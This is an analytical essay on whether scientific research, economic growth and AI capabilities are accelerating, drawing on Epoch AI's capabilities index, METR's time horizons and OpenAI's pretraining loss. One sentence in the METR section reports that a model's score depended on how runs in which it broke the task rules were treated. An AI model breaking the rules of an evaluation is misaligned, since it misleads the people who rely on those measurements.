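The number of human researchers can't grow faster than the population forever, so without a substitute for them, steady progress should eventually slow. AI that does research could be that substitute, and its effect depends on how quickly problems get harder.

The figures of Bloom and colleagues imply that each doubling of chip performance took about 15% more research than the one before. Suppose AI systems did all of this research, and each doubling of chip performance doubled the amount they could do. The research needed for each doubling would grow by 15% while the research done per year grew by 100%, so each doubling would take about 57% as long as the last. If the first took two years, the intervals would be 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 years and so on, and the whole series would add up to less than five years.

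For the US economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity needed more than eight times as much research as the one before. If AI research effort only doubled each time, each doubling of productivity would take more than four times as long as the last. To keep the doubling time constant, firms would have to run many more AI researchers as well as faster ones.

The chip example is also too optimistic because it treats research as pure thought, when engineers also have to build factories and wait for test chips. Nagy and colleagues quote an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. Still, the example shows why doubling times that have long been constant may not stay constant. They depended on the number of human researchers growing by a few per cent a year.

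### Whether discoveries have become less disruptive

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reached a conclusion that seems to support Bloom and colleagues. They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using an index that compares three groups of later work:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the original but none of the works in its reference list, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only works in the list. D approaches 1 if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, because people then cite it alone, and −1 if it builds on earlier work, because people then cite them together. With 30 papers in group a, 10 in b and 60 in c, D is 0.2.

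The average index, measured five years after publication, fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by nearly 80% or more for patents between 1980 and 2010.

Several researchers attribute the decline to flaws in the data. When a database has no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common in old records. If the true average were zero in every year, but references were missing for 40% of papers from 1945 and 2% from 2010, the measured average would fall from 0.40 to 0.02, a decline of 95%. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues found that papers and patents without references accounted for most of the decline, and that a fault in plotting software had kept them off the original charts. Park's team replied that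 a decline remains after allowing for these records.

Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a separate problem in 2023. Reference lists have grown longer, so later authors are more likely to cite something on a paper's list by chance, which lowers the index. Because the size of the decline is so uncertain, the decline adds little to the case that research is getting harder. Bloom and colleagues' evidence is much stronger because it compares measured results, such as crop yields, with the money spent on them.

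Even Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant from year to year, while their share fell as total output grew. That would fit the pattern in chips, where a much larger research effort produced about the same rate of progress.

### More people, more ideas

If new ideas depend on the number of people looking for them, a growing population could make the whole economy accelerate. The economist Michael Kremer developed this argument in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). For most of history, he assumed, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because families grew until food ran short again. More people had more ideas, which in turn fed more people. The population growth rate is then proportional to population:

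dP/dt = k · P²

If a population grows by 0.1% a year at 500 million people, 0.2% at one billion and 0.4% at two billion, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer found that his theory fit population estimates going back a million years fairly well until recent times. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, with the most land and people, was the most densely populated and technically advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out. This order fits his theory, but with five regions, differences in climate, crops and animals could also explain it.

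### Why the population formula failed

Von Foerster's 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026 used the same kind of curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the formula as

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The growth rate that it requires is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it rises from 1.6% a year with 62 years to go to more than 25% with under four. The table compares the formula with rounded estimates of what happened.

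| Start of year | Population by formula | Actual population | Growth rate required | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1995 | 5.8 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion | 26% | 0.9% |

Accounts differ on when the formula failed because some compare growth rates and others compare population size. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk notes, while the formula required it to keep rising. By the late 1970s the growth rate had dropped below the required rate, which is when *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says the divergence became evident. But population had been above the formula's curve and did not fall below it until about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday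 November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts it above the curve as late as 1994.

The forecast therefore looked excellent for about fifteen years after the process behind it had stopped, because the total still matched the prediction. Checking the growth rate could have revealed the problem much earlier.

The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children, which broke the link in Kremer's argument between better technology and more people. Technology kept improving, but families used the gains to live better.

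Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected society to develop some way of controlling its population. If so, the formula was a warning about what would happen without such control. Its failure as a prediction is then less embarrassing for von Foerster, but just as relevant to people who treat a hyperbola as a forecast.

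Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that this hyperbola describes population only from about 1700 to 2000. Before then, population followed a much slower growth curve, which would have left about 0.8 billion people alive today if it had continued. The speed of growth roughly quadrupled around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

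A good fit did not settle the date either. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that, with a slightly different exponent, a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 also matches the population data reasonably well. Yakovenko's own replacement for the hyperbola fits the record up to 2023 closely and peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people, but the world's population is growing by about 70 million a year and has probably passed that maximum already.

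### Economic output and growth modes

Similar curves fit economic output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly follows a quadratic hyperbola, on which output quadruples each time the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity halves. Ending in 1973 makes the fit look better, because world growth slowed afterward. The early data are also weak, since nobody recorded the output of the Roman or Han economies and historians infer it largely from population estimates and guesses about living standards.

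In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy improved on these fits by adding random shocks to the hyperbola. His data ran from 10,000 BC to 2019, and his median date for infinite output was 2047. He read the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse, rather than as a literal forecast. Growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

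In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided history into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate, instead of treating growth as one smooth curve. The economy doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting and every 900 under farming, and now doubles about every 15. On this view, the steady growth since the middle of the twentieth century is normal for an industrial economy rather than a departure from a hyperbola.

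In Hanson's model, a steady growth rate gives no warning of the next change. A farmer in 1500 could not have predicted factories from centuries of farming growth. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new growth mode could appear within a century, with the economy doubling in days. The evidence is weak because history offers only two such transitions. His model can explain the recent slowdown better than a hyperbola can, but it can't be used to predict whether or when growth will speed up again.

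AI might also restore the link between technology and the number of minds. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that growth stopped being hyperbolic when population growth slowed, and that AI could revive it by letting people use money to add researchers. On his account, the 1960 formula failed because an input went missing, and machines could supply it. The argument is sound if AI can do nearly all of a researcher's work, but the number of people will continue to limit the pace if they still have to do some essential part of it.

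### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like on its way to such an explosion. His answer depends on how easily firms can replace labour with computers and software, which he calls information capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of information capital halves relative to wages. If firms respond by using twice as much of it for each worker, the elasticity is 1, and information capital's share of their costs stays the same. If they use more than twice as much, the elasticity is above 1, and that share rises.

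If the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour is above 1, information capital eventually does almost all the work in production as it gets cheaper. The supply of labour then no longer limits growth, because an economy can produce more information capital but can't quickly produce more people. If the elasticity is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck, and even very rapid progress in computing eventually adds little to growth.

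Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then goes off his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, even though workers receive a tiny share of income. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that, oddly, the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation. Economic growth can therefore explode without technology improving any faster, as long as machines can replace enough labour.

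He did not expect consumers to produce the same effect. They would have to spend a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest, but he points out that phones can't replace food. American data since 1929 show spending tending to shift slightly away from the fastest-improving goods.

He then proposed six tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
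|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, since it is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Yes |
| Unmeasured gains from computers showing up in other industries | No |

For the two positive tests, he extended the trend to the point where growth would pass 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity. In his simulation, this happens once capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share has recently risen by just under half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% in America around 2100. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to reach the growth threshold.

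These dates deserve less weight than the tests themselves. A straight-line projection of a process that is supposed to accelerate would tend to put the date too late. On the other hand, capital's share may have risen for reasons unrelated to computers, such as housing costs or measurement errors.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a revised version of the tests monthly. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because automation could move it either way. Capital might accumulate before automation raises output, but each machine might later produce much more. On 1 July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six of its 12 indicators were neutral, including output growth and productivity growth. Four gave mild evidence of transformation, including interest rates and electricity generation. Two gave strong evidence: capital's share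 of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

Both have been rising for a long time. The tracker compares recent figures with the 2010 level, not with a continuation of the earlier trend, so it would count them as evidence even if nothing new had happened. One reason to compare them this way is that a slow approach to a singularity would itself be a long trend. But this comparison means that "strong evidence" does not indicate a recent change caused by AI.

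Capital's share has kept rising since. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year in many decades in which they make up less than half. Capital's rising share is the result that best fits Nordhaus's model, but the growth that should accompany it has yet to appear.

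### American growth and productivity in 2026

Consumer spending and investment in AI helped the American economy grow at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Output per hour of work was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). That is above the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but below the rates of the 1950s and 1960s. At 2.1% a year, output per hour takes 33 years to double.

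Some of the improvement may have little to do with better technology, because output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker or use their existing workers and machines more intensively. Total factor productivity excludes the effect of extra equipment, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also adjusts it for how intensively workers and machines are used. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this adjusted measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 2.5% for output per hour. The adjusted figure is volatile, so one year near zero does not prove that AI has had no effect, but it does not support the idea of a technological boom either.

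Changes in the mix of workers also raise average output per worker. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten each produce $50. If five of the ten leave, average output rises by 2.5%, even though none of the remaining workers produces more and total output falls.

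Building data centres adds to the economy whether or not anyone uses AI productively. The Nightly cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman put the gain from building data centres so far at only 0.3% of GDP, or 0.6% including the related rise in share prices. The two figures are compatible because most of the money is spent on imported equipment, which counts as American investment but not as American output.

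The benefits of using AI are harder to isolate. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of work hours that workers said generative AI saved them rose by 0.6 percentage points in about a year and a half. If they had turned all the saved time into extra output, that would have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 points a year to total factor productivity, according to Fortune (2026). Either gain would be welcome in an economy that grows at around 2% a year, but would fall far short of explosive growth.

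Economists disagree about whether larger gains are on the way. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab behind the tracker, argued in February 2026 that a productivity revival had begun. According to Fortune (2026), he has found a small group of "power users" who delegate whole sequences of tasks to AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. He has long held that new technologies follow a J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money reorganizing and see the benefits only later. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was not convinced and said only that the J-curve might or might not exist. The theory is plausible, since factories took decades to make good use of electricity. However, disappointing early figures are to be expected whether or not a technology eventually raises productivity.

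Kurzweil expected more economic growth by now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes his 2005 prediction that wealth would grow so much that America's debts "will seem like a molehill by 2040". If output per hour grows by 2.5% a year until then, it will be about 40% higher than in 2026, which would make the debt easier to bear but hardly trivial.

The largest technology firms are investing as though growth will be much faster. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarizes an economic model that infers from the firms' budgets what beliefs would justify them. Five firms spent about $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the model's estimates are $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. For that spending to be worthwhile, average economic growth in the model has to rise from 2% to 7% a year. The model assumes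 that the firms are right about their prospects and that investment meets no obstacles, such as a shortage of electricity. Firms may also overspend because each is afraid of falling behind the others. Growth of 7% a year would double the economy every ten years instead of every 35, but it is still only about a third of the rate that Nordhaus would call a singularity.

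## Whether AI capabilities are improving at a rising rate

An acceleration in AI itself would show up late in economic figures, since firms take years to make good use of a new tool. Tests of the models are more direct. Researchers mostly follow progress through an index of test scores, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and how well models predict text. Progress on each has sped up at some point since 2024, but at different times, and the three measure very different things.

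### What a point on the Epoch index means

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark would not do, because no one test can distinguish between models at every level. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics:

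P = σ(a(θ − b))

*P* is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

The formula doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Suppose that, on some question, ten points multiply the odds of a correct answer by nine. If a model at 130 has a 10% chance of answering correctly, a model at 140 has a 50% chance, one at 150 has 90% and one at 160 has about 99%. The rise from 150 to 160 counts as much on the index as the rise from 130 to 140, although it adds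 only about nine percentage points to the chance of a correct answer, compared with 40.

All the scores except the two fixed ones are estimates. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126, with a 90% confidence interval from 121 to 130, so a difference of a point or two means little. A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software tests alone by 167 to 164.

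### What an hour on the time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

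A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

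The human times are how long a task takes a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an employee's day of work. A task also counts as long only if it is one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

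### Four measures and eight curves

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. It fitted eight curves to each.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
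| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a fixed proportion each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

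Epoch AI put METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in hours. An exponential curve on that scale means double-exponential growth, which Kurzweil's equations also produce.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured the error in the curve's predictions for the next six months. It then added the next result to the data and repeated the test. It also dropped observations one at a time, or in short blocks, to check whether a curve's ranking depended on one unusual AI model.

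Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and their developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves in which the pace rises continuously also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

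WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, which is not how developers have recently trained their models to work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures all lean towards programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they covered different skills.

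### One change of pace or a continuing acceleration

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If the pace rose only once, the index will go on gaining 14 points a year. If the pace keeps rising by the same factor, the yearly gain will reach 33 points and then 76. A test on the whole record can reject a constant pace in either case, as it did for computers, but only a pace that keeps rising leads towards a Singularity.

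Epoch AI's scores up to mid-2026 look more like a single change in the rate of improvement. Reasoning models gained 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or just under 15 points a year in both periods. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is about what the same pace would give by autumn 2026.

The acceleration may have begun before reasoning models, however. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, then by ten points in less than 11 months, ending with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the index began accelerating in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. GPT-4's score is uncertain enough that the slow stretch could partly be an error, but the dates suggest that something else, perhaps an earlier use of reinforcement learning, was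 already speeding up progress.

The faster pace could also be temporary. Developers at first used little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power, the amount it uses can grow only about as fast as the total.

If AI speeds up AI research, that would be a reason to expect the rate of improvement to change more than once. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for evidence that it does. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models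 from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter replotted the scores that remain public and found that they also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

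The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and because OpenAI then led the field, the industry's best score also began to rise faster. Anthropic's models kept their earlier pace until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI research had sped up twice, the best models would now be improving at four times the original rate, but they are not. Each company may have gained once from the same training method, Anthropic later than OpenAI. A second speed-up at either company would be much better evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

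### How frequent releases imitate faster progress

More frequent launches can make progress look faster even when the pace of research has not changed. Suppose a laboratory's private models improve by a steady 12 points a year. If it releases one model a year, the newest public model is on average six months old and six points behind the private one. If it switches to a release every two months, the average lag falls to one month and one point. The switch adds five points to the public score, so that year's gain is 17 points instead of 12.

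OpenAI and Anthropic have made almost exactly that switch. More releases also bring more chances for a lucky score to set a record. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis three times, first with only the main numbered models, then with the best score available on each day, and then with the gains between records spread evenly over the days between them. Its conclusions held each time. Frequent releases may slightly exaggerate the acceleration, but they do not seem to have caused it.

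### METR's doubling times

In January 2026 METR revised its tests, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). METR estimated new horizons for 14 models and compared the trends.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
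| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row uses the old estimates for the three pre-2023 models in both cases. The horizon's doubling time was about seven months over the whole period and has been a little over four months since 2023.

The doubling times get shorter down the table, but this does not show that they are still shrinking, because each row includes all the models in the row below. If the doubling time had dropped just once, around the start of 2024, later starting dates would still give shorter averages, because they would leave out more of the slow years.

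The choice of tasks matters nearly as much as the choice of dates. On the new tasks, METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models were the same. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that it is now measuring a slightly different quantity.

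The long tasks are the weakest part of the data, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates were consistently double the true times, the newest models' horizons could appear up to twice their true length. Older models' horizons would hardly change, because those models fail the long tasks anyway, so the trend would look steeper than it was.

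The tests also became too easy. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how the analysis treated runs in which the model broke the rules.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks and published new results on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon rose from 320 minutes to 40 hours, almost three doublings, within a year.

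Doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is very fast, but it is slower than the 89-day doubling time METR estimated in January for models since 2024. The tasks have changed again, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit a doubling time that fell once and then stayed roughly constant.

METR has preferred an exponential trend. In its original 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The data for that comparison ended in March 2025, when only a few reasoning models existed, so Epoch AI, whose analysis came a year later, had a better chance of seeing a break in the trend. METR also rejects a logistic curve for now, because it has seen no slowdown, and without one the ceiling is very hard to estimate.

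### OpenAI's pretraining record

Before a model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, its developer trains it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the usual measure of success is the loss, or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next, and the sum runs over n tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", in which the model is given the first three words and p is the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Lower loss is better. If the loss falls by 0.1, the probability assigned to the right token rises by about 10.5% on average, whatever the starting level.

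Companies normally keep their models' text-prediction loss secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that developers would adopt the loss as a shared measure for safety standards. He argued that the loss tracks underlying progress because most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict text.

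*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the code, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The average probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of code therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

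METR left a newer internal model out of the calculation and described what further data would help interpret the change. The faster pace is based on less than a year of releases and also depends on which models OpenAI chose to build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025. OpenAI had thus reached that level more than a year earlier and then returned to smaller models, which partly explains the slow fall before 2026.

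OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which may also distort the curve. Suppose a piece of code took up 1,000 tokens under the old system and 900 under the new one. If a model predicted the whole piece equally well, its loss per token would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, which would cancel more than two years of progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz warns that the published figures may not correct for the change. If they don't, the early progress was faster than it looks and the acceleration smaller. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small.

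The most plausible alternative to a lasting acceleration is that a backlog of delayed improvements was released at once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved its problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model OpenAI finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving together.

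This effect could be large. Suppose a company's methods improve steadily by one unit a year. Its models improve at the same rate for two years, do not improve for the next two, and then gain the whole backlog along with any new progress in the following six months. The models improve by two units in the first four years and by 2.5 in the last six months, which is ten times as fast. A sevenfold acceleration can therefore appear even if research has not sped up. The backlog can be used up only once, so another year or two of data should show which explanation is right.

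### Why loss and ability can diverge

The loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own curve and emphasized that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

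In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, comes from outside pretraining. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that about half of the progress came from outside pretraining. The result may not apply to the leading companies, whose models are larger and whose methods are secret.

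Progress also sped up at different times on the two measures. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the index rose by 27 points. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index kept rising at roughly its previous pace, at least until the summer. The benefits of better pretraining may take time to appear, because later stages of training build on it. But the two measures record different improvements, so combining them doesn't show one long acceleration.

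### Whether the scale creates the acceleration

Measuring whether AI progress is accelerating assumes that equal steps on a scale represent equal amounts of progress. Ability has no natural unit like the metre, so a change of scale can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one. Suppose a company releases four models, a year apart, and each makes half as many errors on a test as the last. The error rate falls by a steady 50% a year, but the average number of questions per error doubles, so it rises by a larger amount each year.

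| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% | Slowing down |
| Times the error rate has halved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Steady |
| Questions per error | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Speeding up |

Every row correctly describes the same four results. This objection applies especially to the Epoch index because the logistic formula determines the spacing between its scores. Another formula could keep the models in the same order but put more distance between the recent ones. The index's agreement with other measures only partly answers the objection, since the mathematics index and METR's horizon also use logistic curves.

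METR measures its horizon in hours of work, which need not be proportional to ability. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work in a task. Its 50% horizon is then about 0.69 divided by that hourly error rate. If better training lowers the rate in equal steps from 10% to 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, the horizon grows from 7 hours to 9, 12, 17 and 35, and one more step, to zero, would make it infinite. The horizon therefore grows hyperbolically while the error rate falls steadily.

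The objection that apparent acceleration depends on the choice of scale is weaker when people care about the unit itself. A manager who wants to delegate a week-long project needs to know whether a model can finish it, even if the step from a day to a week is small on some other scale. Error rates also matter in themselves, because they determine how much of a model's work somebody has to check. If the length of task that AI can complete grows tenfold a year, that is a real change in the work it can do, whatever scale is used to plot it.

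Some comparisons also hold under any rescaling because they depend only on order and dates. Epoch AI's estimates put o1 ahead of GPT-4.5, which came out two months later, and no rescaling can reverse that order. A smooth rescaling also can't put a sharp corner in a straight line. This would be a stronger reply if the data clearly showed a corner, but smoothly rising curves predicted some of the measures nearly as well as two straight lines did.

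Forecasts are the most useful check. If Epoch AI stretched the scale of its index, an exponential might fit better than two straight lines, but its forecasts would be much the same when converted back into test scores. The evidence that models since 2024 have done better than the earlier trend predicted is therefore fairly secure. Whether to call this "acceleration" depends more on the scale, and a claim that progress is hyperbolic depends on it most.

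### Work that a program can't check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. The measures mostly cover these same subjects, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Even in programming, AI-written changes that pass automatic tests are often not good enough for the people who maintain the software. In a March 2026 study summarized in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of them. In METR's November results, models did worse on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

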